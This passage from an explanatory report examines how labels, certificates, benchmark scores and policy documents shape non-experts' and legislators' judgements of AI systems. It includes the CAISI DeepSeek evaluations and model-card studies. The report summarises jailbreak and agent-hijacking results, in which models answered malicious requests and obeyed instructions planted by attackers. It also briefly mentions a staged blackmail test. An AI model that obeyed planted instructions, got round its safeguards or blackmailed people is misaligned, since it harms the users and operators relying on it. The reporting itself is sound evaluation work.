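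De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the before-and-after problem by showing labels to only some participants. They ran three experiments with fictional systems and seven-point scales, and distinguished cognitive trust (the belief that a system is competent) from affective trust (the belief that it is honest and means well).

The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and personal messages. They imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applications with an AI system called MyJob. Half saw a label for trustworthy AI and a short explanation of it. The second experiment had 232 participants and added a longer label, which listed seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI.

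The third had 846 participants, chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two systems, either for high-stakes decisions about jobs and university places or for recommending music and television series. Half of the participants saw the longer label on the first system and no label on the second, while the other half saw no labels.

| Comparison | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
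|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: short label against none | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Experiment 2: short label against none | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Experiment 2: longer label against none | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Experiment 3: longer label against none | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |
| Experiment 3: unlabelled system rated after a labelled one, against one rated after another unlabelled system | −0.29 | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.29 |

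Labels raised trust every time, but by very different amounts. The first two experiments used the same short label, the same fictional system and similar groups of mostly young people living in Germany, yet the effect on cognitive trust was more than twice as large in the second. The 95 percent intervals, 0.52 to 1.38 and 1.75 to 2.36, don't overlap. De Almeida and colleagues don't explain the difference, and a certifier can't assume that any particular figure will hold for its own label.

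The longer label raised trust more than the short one did, although participants learned nothing about how MyJob had performed on any of the seven requirements. The longer label would deserve more trust if a certifier had checked all seven, but a certifier that printed the list without checking the requirements would probably get much the same response.

In the last row of the table, people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. De Almeida and colleagues call this a negative spillover. It may harm a good product whose developer can't afford certification, but it may also be sensible, since a missing label is evidence of weakness if most developers apply for one. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't vary the systems' true quality. Participants also read a statement that the second system had not received a label, which shoppers seldom see.

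In the third experiment, the label had a similar effect for high-stakes and low-stakes uses, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found that ratings rose more for high-stakes uses. Their participants rated high-stakes systems lower to begin with, which left more room for a rise.

Not every study finds that labels raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which seals generally had no effect on trust but did raise it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Careful readers should respond this way if the institution deserves their trust. Participants wanted seals for independent verification of AI systems more than any other kind, but understood them the least.

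### When the system's true quality varies

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of good and weak AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and weak ones 15 percent. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55 percent of the time. Participants earned money for each right answer.

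Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy figure of about 65 or 90 percent beside each name. All the good systems and a third of the weak ones had the high figure. A low figure therefore always meant the system was weak, but a high one, like an imperfect label, could belong to either kind. The second and third columns below follow from these numbers, and the last gives the measured gain.

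| Weak systems among the ten | Chance that a system showing 90% is good | Chance that it answers correctly | Extra right answers per ten decisions when people saw the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Imperfect figures helped participants avoid the worst systems and improved their results, as long as the market wasn't full of weak products. But the figures did not change how often participants handed decisions to an AI. Where nine of the ten systems were weak, the best policy was to ignore all of them, including those showing 90 percent, yet participants still handed over about a third of their decisions. Where only three were weak, they handed over about 60 percent, which was too few, since even a system chosen at random would have been right about two times in three.

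Another group of 30 people saw enough information to identify the one good system among nine weak ones. They got about three more decisions in ten right than people who saw only names. They used the AI for only 58 percent of decisions, even though they knew the good system was right 90 percent of the time.

The weak product in the experiment was unrealistically bad. Each task had two possible answers, so a system that is right 15 percent of the time does much worse than chance, and few companies could sell one. Participants also learned after each decision whether it was right, which buyers often don't. The figures might help less when products differ less in quality.

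Another experiment compared certified and uncertified AI systems of differing reliability. According to a consultancy's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used a system that identified bacterial infestations. Beforehand, they trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people more when it was certified, which lowered their trust. According to the summary, certification also helped users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often. The figures deserve some caution because this account is second-hand and from a commercial site.

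If that summary is right, experience corrects some of the false reassurance a certificate creates, but only when people notice the software's mistakes. Someone who uses a route planner will find out when it goes wrong, but a job applicant rejected by certified software probably won't.

### Labels with several levels

Christina Pfeuffer, a psychologist in Germany, argues that a label should show how well a product did, not only that it passed. She draws on the Nutri-Score, a European food label that grades products by nutritional value. A pass mark leaves buyers unsure whether an unmarked product failed or never applied. With a graded label, a product that an examiner judged weak would carry a low grade.

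This works only if weak products have to display the label, because a company that expects a red light will not volunteer for one. Erlei and colleagues note the same pattern in food labelling, where makers of healthier products tend to disclose and others often don't. They also note that compulsory labels shifted demand by making bad qualities visible.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with low, intermediate or high ratings for data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell as the rating improved. Labels with text produced more trust than traffic-light symbols, but people would pay more for a better rating when it appeared as a symbol.

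Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, repeated the test with 100 people, more realistic advertisements and a single traffic-light label covering seven requirements. Green raised trust, acceptance and intention to use, and red lowered them. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label.

In both studies, people rated products without a label about the same as products with the intermediate label. Pfeuffer regards this as a bias because participants had no information to justify a middling judgement. But someone who knows nothing about a product can reasonably assume that it is average, and whether an average product would get the intermediate label depends on where the certifier sets the thresholds.

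Pfeuffer set no thresholds because she thinks nobody yet has objective criteria for sorting AI products into levels. Her participants learned only that a product met the seven requirements to a low, intermediate or high degree. The studies show that people understand traffic-light labels and respond to them, but not that an amber rating would be meaningful. In the 2026 study, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red products less, even though the levels had no definition.

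### The CE mark

The European Union's AI Act requires a CE mark on high-risk AI systems, including software for choosing job applicants. Europeans already know the mark from toys and kettles. A company that applies it declares that its product meets the legal requirements, which for high-risk AI cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the company itself assesses whether its product meets those requirements, without an outside examiner.

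A job applicant who sees the CE mark can conclude that the company has taken legal responsibility for its claim that the system complies, but not that a public authority tested the software. Assuming that an authority did would be an understandable mistake, since many people want governments to award AI labels. In the survey by Scharowski and colleagues, 49 percent thought a government should award them, 37 percent preferred a non-governmental organisation, and only 5 percent chose a company. The survey didn't ask what people believe the CE mark means.

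Scharowski and colleagues also describe products that have carried the mark without meeting European standards. Other organisations responded with additional quality labels, which added to consumers' confusion.

Buyers can just as easily misread a missing mark as a breach of the law. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so buyers need to check which date applies to a product.

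### Why an imperfect label can still be worth having

Without a label, people rarely read the evidence carefully. City buyers rely on security certificates because they can't judge a vendor's tests, and most parents have even less information to judge by. In the worked example, a parent who always chose a labelled chatbot would end up with an unsuitable one 21 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a parent who chose at random. The label prevents nearly a third of the unsuitable choices and takes almost no effort to use.

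Labels can also change the products. Erlei and colleagues cite research on restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades improved kitchens' practices and moved customers towards the better ones. Public report cards for hospitals and doctors also influenced patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to avoid difficult cases. An AI company could similarly improve its system or submit only the version most likely to pass.

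Apple's privacy labels for apps, often called nutrition labels, show the limits of labels whose facts come from the seller. Erlei and colleagues list such labels among the measures that often fail in practice, because companies report selectively or the information takes too much effort to understand. A short certificate from a strict examiner could easily be more useful to a parent than a long, flattering list of facts from the seller.

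Certifiers could make their labels much easier to interpret by publishing how many applicants they reject. If a certifier had assessed 400 chatbots and rejected none, a journalist could point out that its label did not separate good chatbots from bad ones.

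## How policymakers use evaluation findings

Labels and certificates mostly guide people choosing a product, while legislators and officials can use evaluation findings to make rules that bind everyone else. They may treat a finding as a reason to act, make a test result the trigger for a legal requirement, or cite a result to support a position they already hold.

A finding is a good reason to act if it shows a problem that the proposed action would reduce. A senator who wants to ban an AI system from government computers because it leaks passwords needs evidence that the system leaks them when people use it as civil servants would, and that the permitted alternatives leak fewer. Smaller steps need less evidence, so one convincing demonstration can justify an inquiry but not a ban.

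A legal trigger is a test result that changes somebody's duties, for example by requiring a developer to report to the government once its model passes a threshold. Companies will dispute scores close to the threshold, so the test needs fixed settings, a known margin of error and an examiner the developer can't influence. Unlike a company seeking a label, which needs a high score, a company trying to avoid a duty benefits if its model does badly.

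When a politician cites a finding to support a position they already hold, the evidence can be very weak, because they would hold the position without it. A reader can recognise this use by asking whether the opposite result would have changed the politician's mind. If not, the finding may still be accurate, but it isn't the reason for the policy.

### Do people in policy believe scores?

Policymakers, like other non-experts, may not simply believe a published score. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy.

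The interviewees all used benchmarks to compare models, and a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it chosen. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. In research, beating the previous best score was usually enough, but people in product and policy wanted more. A research scientist in policy said that a benchmark meant to inform policy has to measure "absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores 70 to 80 percent, which might be too low to rely on, or very good if human lawyers score 60 percent.

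These interviews suggest that not everyone who sees a score believes it, but they are weak evidence about legislators. The three interviewees who worked in policy were two research scientists and a senior manager. Hardy and colleagues found many interviewees through professional networks, and they warn that people in interviews may want to appear competent, so someone who had chosen a model because of one number might not have mentioned it. Some interviewees did describe relying on scores. The researchers marked 10 transcript passages about decisions based directly on a benchmark result, 14 about decisions that a result influenced, and 2 in which a result made no difference.

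A buyer can reasonably reject a model for a low score, since a translation system that fails on simple sentences will probably fail on contracts. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is much less conclusive, because poor testing can also produce one. An official who treated a low score on a bioweapons test as equally conclusive would be falsely reassured.

### Separating the claim from the test

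Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, give policymakers a method for checking what developers claim. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI published the guide, which has three steps:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns something that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence.
2. State the claim exactly.
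3. Look at the evidence and ask whether it supports that claim.

For the last step, the guide has policymakers ask whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established measure, measures the intended ability instead of something like test-taking skill, gives results that hold in other settings, and takes account of what happens when people act on the result.

Salaudeen and colleagues try the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score 65 percent. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of that format in those three sciences. It gives weaker support for claims about specialised science in general, because the test has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. It is largely inadequate support for claims about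 "graduate-level reasoning", which would need evidence from other kinds of reasoning, such as logical puzzles or philosophy.

The guide's own method doesn't support its opening claim that the gap between tests and claims is driving misguided policy decisions. Salaudeen and colleagues name a law that uses benchmarks, the European Union's AI Act, but no decision that went wrong because of one. Article 51 of the Act lists benchmarks among the tools for identifying the most capable general-purpose models, but it also presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which can be established without a benchmark.

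The guide reports no trial with policymakers, so whether it improves their conclusions is unknown. Officials may also be unable to answer some of its questions. Someone without scientific training can notice that GPQA has no engineering questions, but would struggle to judge whether it rewards test-taking skill.

### Designing tests for readers with one minute

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on how the American think tank RAND designs AI tests for policymakers, Wei says they may have about a minute to read a one-page summary. He advises evaluators to test abilities that would prompt policymakers to act and that connect to something they can do, such as tightening export controls. This can mean testing an ability that isn't the most worrying.

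RAND is open about this purpose, but if every evaluator worked this way, legislators would see results chosen to prompt action and could mistake them for a fair sample of what AI systems do. The Anthropic employee who wanted the blackmail test to make a strong impression on policymakers was reasoning similarly to RAND. A company's launch announcement has the opposite bias.

Wei also ranks test methods by realism, with more realistic methods taking more time, money and expertise. Multiple-choice questions are the least realistic, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance. RAND wants to give policymakers an overview of many models, which is much easier with tests that need fewer resources, so the simplest comparisons tend to come from the least realistic tests.

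His remedy for bare numbers is to connect each one to a model of the risk. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a trial finds that an AI system doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of a dangerous laboratory procedure, from 10 to 20 percent. If the procedure has five such steps and success at each is independent, the chance of finishing goes from

0.1⁵ = 0.00001 to 0.2⁵ = 0.00032

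or from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,100. A one-page summary could report that the system doubles a novice's success, that it makes the danger 32 times greater, or that novices would still fail 99.97 percent of the time. All three statements are accurate. To choose a policy, an official would also need to know how many people are likely to try, which the trial didn't measure. With ten attempts a year, a success would be very unlikely in any decade. With 10,000, there would be about three a year.

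Wei also warns that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten successive models is 10 percent riskier than the one before it, no single comparison looks alarming, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the one that preceded the first.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the technology industry with R1, a model that combined high performance with low training costs. On 30 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to test leading Chinese models.

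The public learned about the results indirectly. CAISI wrote a technical report, NIST issued a press statement, and journalists and politicians commented on both. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI noted in the report that its measurements had known "methodological limitations" and that including a model did not assert its "superiority over any other model". The second caveat concerns only what a model's inclusion implies, so reading it as a retraction of the scores would wrongly favour DeepSeek.

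Neither caveat appears in NIST's press statement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The statement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who says that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that DeepSeek's weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

In December 2025 CAISI published these scores for DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, and for three of the American models. They are percentages of tasks solved.

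| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| General knowledge, several languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
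| Science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests, so Lutnick was right that the best American model led. Its lead was large in cybersecurity and less than one point in general knowledge. But DeepSeek V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 on three tests, one of them narrowly, and beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, on six. "American AI dominates" therefore fairly summarizes GPT-5's results, but not those of American models in general.

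NIST was more careful in its list of findings than Lutnick was in his sentence, because it compared the best model from each country. MeriTalk then reported that the three DeepSeek models fell behind the four American ones on almost every benchmark, but the table contradicts this. MeriTalk also misstated NIST's cost finding. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best, and MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35 percent more. If one product costs 65 cents and another costs a dollar, the second costs about 54 percent more.

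The security results were stronger. With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by attackers to divert them from their tasks. The tests were run in a simulated environment, but a company planning to let such an agent read strangers' emails still has good reason to worry.

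NIST also reported, without giving a base rate, that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gave rates for a single set of questions. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for American models. On those figures, an official working in English would see them in about one answer in 20, roughly double the American rate.

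Applying Stanford's method to Lutnick's statement means splitting it into separate claims, because the evidence for each is very different.

| Claim | What CAISI tested | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's best model trails the best American one | Ability on tests in several fields | Yes, though the gap varies greatly between fields |
| Relying on DeepSeek's models is dangerous | Jailbreaking and hijacking in simulations | Largely, for agents that handle untrusted text without extra safeguards |
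| Relying on foreign AI is dangerous | Three models from one Chinese company | No, because CAISI tested no models from other foreign companies |

Later evidence also weakens the claim about foreign AI. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more robust against both kinds of attack than the other downloadable Chinese models it had evaluated. This time CAISI noted among its findings that people who run a downloadable model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model does on such tests. This limit also applies to gpt-oss.

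### A bill that came before the evidence

After the AI standards institute's report on DeepSeek came out, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said he was hopeful that it would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) suggested that the findings could help members of Congress who wanted a ban.

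Months earlier, LaHood had sponsored a broader bill to ban Chinese AI systems from the federal government, according to SecurityWeek. The evaluation supported a position he already held, and his wording made this clear, since he hoped the findings would persuade other people. An undecided colleague could reasonably have treated the same findings as a reason to act.

CAISI's findings only partly support a device ban. At the launch of the broader bill, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that AI controlled by foreign adversaries threatened "our data and our government operations". CAISI's staff ran DeepSeek's models on local computers rather than through the company's own service, according to Ticong. The results are therefore evidence about how easily attackers can manipulate the models, but not about what happens to information that a civil servant types into DeepSeek's app. Supporters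 of a ban need other evidence for that part of their case. The capability scores did little to support the argument about data, which supporters could have made even if DeepSeek had matched GPT-5 on every test.

Politicians had cited weaker evidence earlier that year. At a House hearing on DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, one speaker mentioned an evaluation that found DeepSeek's model the least effective of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons. The transcript has the word "philanthropic" where the speaker probably said "Anthropic", which would make the evaluator one of DeepSeek's competitors. The ranking also doesn't establish that the model was dangerous, because a model can refuse fewer questions than its rivals and still lack any information that would help someone make a weapon.

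Opening an investigation requires less evidence than imposing a ban. In April 2026 two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into the use of Chinese models by American companies, including Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes a coding assistant. The hijacking results would be a fair reason to ask Anysphere what safeguards it uses. They would not support the claim in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", because that depends on how the companies run the models and who relies on their products.

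### The same evaluation nine months later

In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited the DeepSeek findings in an argument about whether the government should publish evaluations. In a letter, he asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that the centre had published research on security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models so that businesses and others could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

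Budd's footnote for this cites the press statement, not the technical report. The first part of the sentence is accurate, but "unsafe Chinese platforms" goes further than the source, because CAISI had tested one company's models and no platforms. Those models were also out of date by the time of the letter. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro in April, and the letter also cites an evaluation of that model, which covers ability and cost but includes no results on jailbreaking or hijacking. Budd's footnotes therefore contain evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to manipulate, but no evidence on whether V4 Pro was.

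CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 would have been awkward for anyone still repeating the claims of 2025. It found V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The secretary of CAISI's parent department had praised American dominance seven months earlier, so a sceptical reader might have expected the centre to favour American companies. Its publication of a result in DeepSeek's favour is some evidence against that bias.

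CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures showed it roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. The company chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included tests that weren't public. That gives officials a good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate.

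To calculate the lag, CAISI treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 200 points mean three times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds on any given task. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

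A single score for ability is useful to a reader in a hurry, but it hides differences between fields. On a mathematics competition, V4 scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent, although CAISI partly estimated V4's score from a sample. The single score weights five fields equally, which may not suit an official concerned only with cyberattacks.

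Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Budd's letter also says CAISI was told to "cease" publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the same report, says CAISI was told to pause while the government implemented a new executive order. The centre did publish afterwards. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, and of its successor GLM-5.3, released in August.

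### Tests and summaries required by law

Under the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, test results determine which AI models count as "covered frontier models". According to Budd's letter, the order directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold for that designation. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, adds that developers are to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access.

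Keeping the hacking tasks secret protects the test, but if the threshold is secret too, outsiders can't judge what the classification means. Semafor reported that officials finished the framework for these reviews by their 1 August deadline and that the White House would not comment on whether it would release the framework. A journalist who learns only that a model is "covered" can conclude that it passed some threshold for cyber ability, but not whether it passed narrowly or what it can do to a defended network.

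California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires disclosure but doesn't set a score that models must reach. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this summary in a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made in good faith. Developers may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

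The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter send detailed reports on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

A lay reader can learn from such documents what a developer concluded about the worst dangers and whether anyone outside the company was involved. In its 2026 system card, for instance, Anthropic publicly admitted a move from "very low" to "low", and it can be held to that admission. A reader can't infer that a regulator agreed with the conclusion or that the model met a minimum standard.

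Summaries under SB 53 also cover less than the word "safety" suggests. They concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A head teacher could read a complete and honest summary for the model behind Pip, the invented school chatbot, and still not know how Pip answers a distressed thirteen-year-old.

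## Which formats lead readers to better conclusions

A law can make a developer publish a summary, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A few researchers have tested how changing the document affects readers. Most measured how fast people worked, which version they preferred or how well they wrote about it. Few checked whether readers reached the right conclusion about the system, which is harder because someone must first establish what that conclusion is.

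### A short card against a full report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short card about an AI system with a longer report that covered the same points. To design the card, they ran three focus groups with 12 people (five developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public). Participants wanted plain language, benefits as well as risks, and a way to report problems. The card pairs each kind of risk with measures against it, lists the data and models the system uses, and shows the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act on a coloured bar.

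The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States and showed them two hypothetical supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person read the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote a short email for or against each. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

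| Readers | Email rating, report then card | Average time, report then card | Usability score out of 100, report then card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17, 3.53 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s | 59, 67 | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31, 3.59 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s | 58, 69 | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91, 2.92 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s | 49, 63 | 70% |

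The card did better on every measure. Members of the public who used it even wrote better emails than compliance experts who used the report.

The ratings measure how well people argued, not whether they were right. The top score went to emails that were specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments. An email in favour of the face-recognition checkout and one against it could both score 5, and the average ratings for the two positions were almost identical. The scoring may also have favoured the card. The criteria included risks and mitigations, which the card lists side by side, so anyone who followed the card would have covered both.

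Some features of the card could lead readers to conclude more than it supports. It gives each model's accuracy without a margin of error, though Bogucka and colleagues note that designers could add one. The colour of the bar depends on what the system is for, so a face-recognition checkout would be marked "high risk" whether it had been tested thoroughly or badly. One developer who used the card suspected that there "may be something missing in the big picture". That was a sensible reaction to a short document, but the experiment had no measure that would credit it.

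### Shorter cards and interactive cards

Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, tested shorter and longer model cards on non-experts. According to Bogucka and colleagues, readers found the longer cards harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These are readers' impressions, so they don't show which version led to sounder conclusions. The longer cards may have seemed harder because they contained important caveats, and the slight loss of trust could be good or bad, depending on how trustworthy the AI was.

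Crisan and colleagues let readers try a model from inside its model card. Their example model labeled sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type in a sentence, upload their own data, or see how well the model handled text about a particular group, such as veterans.

Ten experts first looked at a mock-up alongside a standard model card. All ten doubted that an analyst without training would understand a model card or know how to act on it. Three said that terms such as accuracy, precision and recall could confuse even students of machine learning, and one had students who needed a "cheat sheet". Another expert initially concluded that the model performed well for one group, but changed their mind after noticing how few examples the result was based on. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a detail in a document can correct a reader's conclusion. The next version of the card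 included a warning when a group was very small.

Twenty analysts then tried a working version of the interactive card. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work, although four complained of too much information. The study measured which card analysts preferred and how well they felt they understood it. Everyone read the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they tried the interactive one. They had also seen a demonstration of the interactive card. The analysts had no formal training in machine learning, but 11 had advanced or expert skills in it or in data science. A procurement officer would probably find either card harder.

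A smaller study had the opposite result. For Hugging Face's *User Studies*, eight people, including a lawyer, two engineers and an executive assistant, commented on three card designs. They found an ordinary text card concise and readable, but an interactive card from Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, overwhelmed most of them. Several suggested adding it on top of a basic card for advanced readers. The demonstration that Crisan's analysts received could explain part of the difference, but both groups are too small to settle the question.

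The same eight people ranked the sections of a model card as readers and as writers. They read the section on bias, risks and limitations second, but found it the hardest to write. Cards are therefore likely to be weakest in a section that people read early.

### A summary view for policymakers

Reuel and colleagues, whose audit found that most published scores omit basic settings, built a website that shows each record in two views. The default summary view is for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers, and the research view adds technical details. The summary view briefly notes what each test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. It also states who reported a score and warns when scores may not be comparable.

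The design draws on interviews held between February and April 2026. The paper reports 10 interviews in some places and 12 in others, but its table lists 12 people. The five with policy roles all said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details, and all cared about who had reported a result. Three of the five also ran or led evaluations for government bodies, so they knew far more about testing than most legislators do.

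The interviewees generally liked the site, and one policy specialist called the time it saved "huge". But they were recruited through the researchers' own networks and gave their opinions to the people developing the tool. Their comments are evidence of what they preferred and how much time they thought they saved. Reuel and colleagues plan more systematic tests with users.

Putting technical findings into plain language can also change their meaning. When the settings needed to repeat a test are missing, the summary view displays the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." But the basic check is for the temperature and the limit on answer length, so a developer could publish every prompt and still receive that warning for leaving out the temperature. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the company was hiding its prompts.

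The summary view also doesn't show whether a score is good enough. Its one-sentence description of the scoring method, "Higher scores rank higher", helps readers compare two models but not decide whether either can do a job. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out that judgement because it depends on the use and the country. Policy researchers in an earlier study wanted this information about absolute ability, and an official would still need a specialist to supply it.

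### A fact-check for journalists

The website comes with a guide for reporters, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*. It sets out a three-minute check for a claim that a model leads on some benchmark:

1. Find the model's page.
2. See whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.
3. See how much of the record the testers documented.
4. Check that the scores being compared come from the same version of the test and use the same measure.
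5. Check whether anybody tested the area that the claim is about.

The guide also suggests safer wording than "the best", such as saying that a model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark. A blank in the database means that nobody reported a result, not that the model scored zero. Reporters should date each figure and name the organisation that measured it.

This advice would prevent many errors that readers make with benchmark scores, but the last step could cause a new one. If no evaluation matches a company's safety claim, the guide tells reporters that "the absence is your story". But the database contains only results that people have contributed or its software has collected. The company may have published the missing test in its own system card, so a reporter needs to look there before accusing the company of not testing.

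The fourth step also depends on software that identifies when two names refer to the same benchmark. In a check of 200 randomly chosen names, it handled 77.4 percent of benchmark names and 98.3 percent of model names correctly. If the software merges two different benchmarks, the site may warn that organisations disagree about a score even though they measured different things.

None of the steps involves finding out how many trials the testers ran or whether they staged the situation. The check would therefore have done little to prevent the blackmail headlines of May 2025, which were not about benchmark rankings. The coalition gives no evidence on whether reporters who follow the guide write more accurate stories.

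### Model cards for policymakers

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, by Brooks, Huang and Mace, proposes a plain-language model card for officials. Congress would authorise NIST to design a template, federal agencies would adapt it, and companies would fill it in voluntarily, although an agency could require one from its suppliers. The card would cover the model's purpose, data sources, performance, known limits and effects on society, and how it compares with models from other countries.

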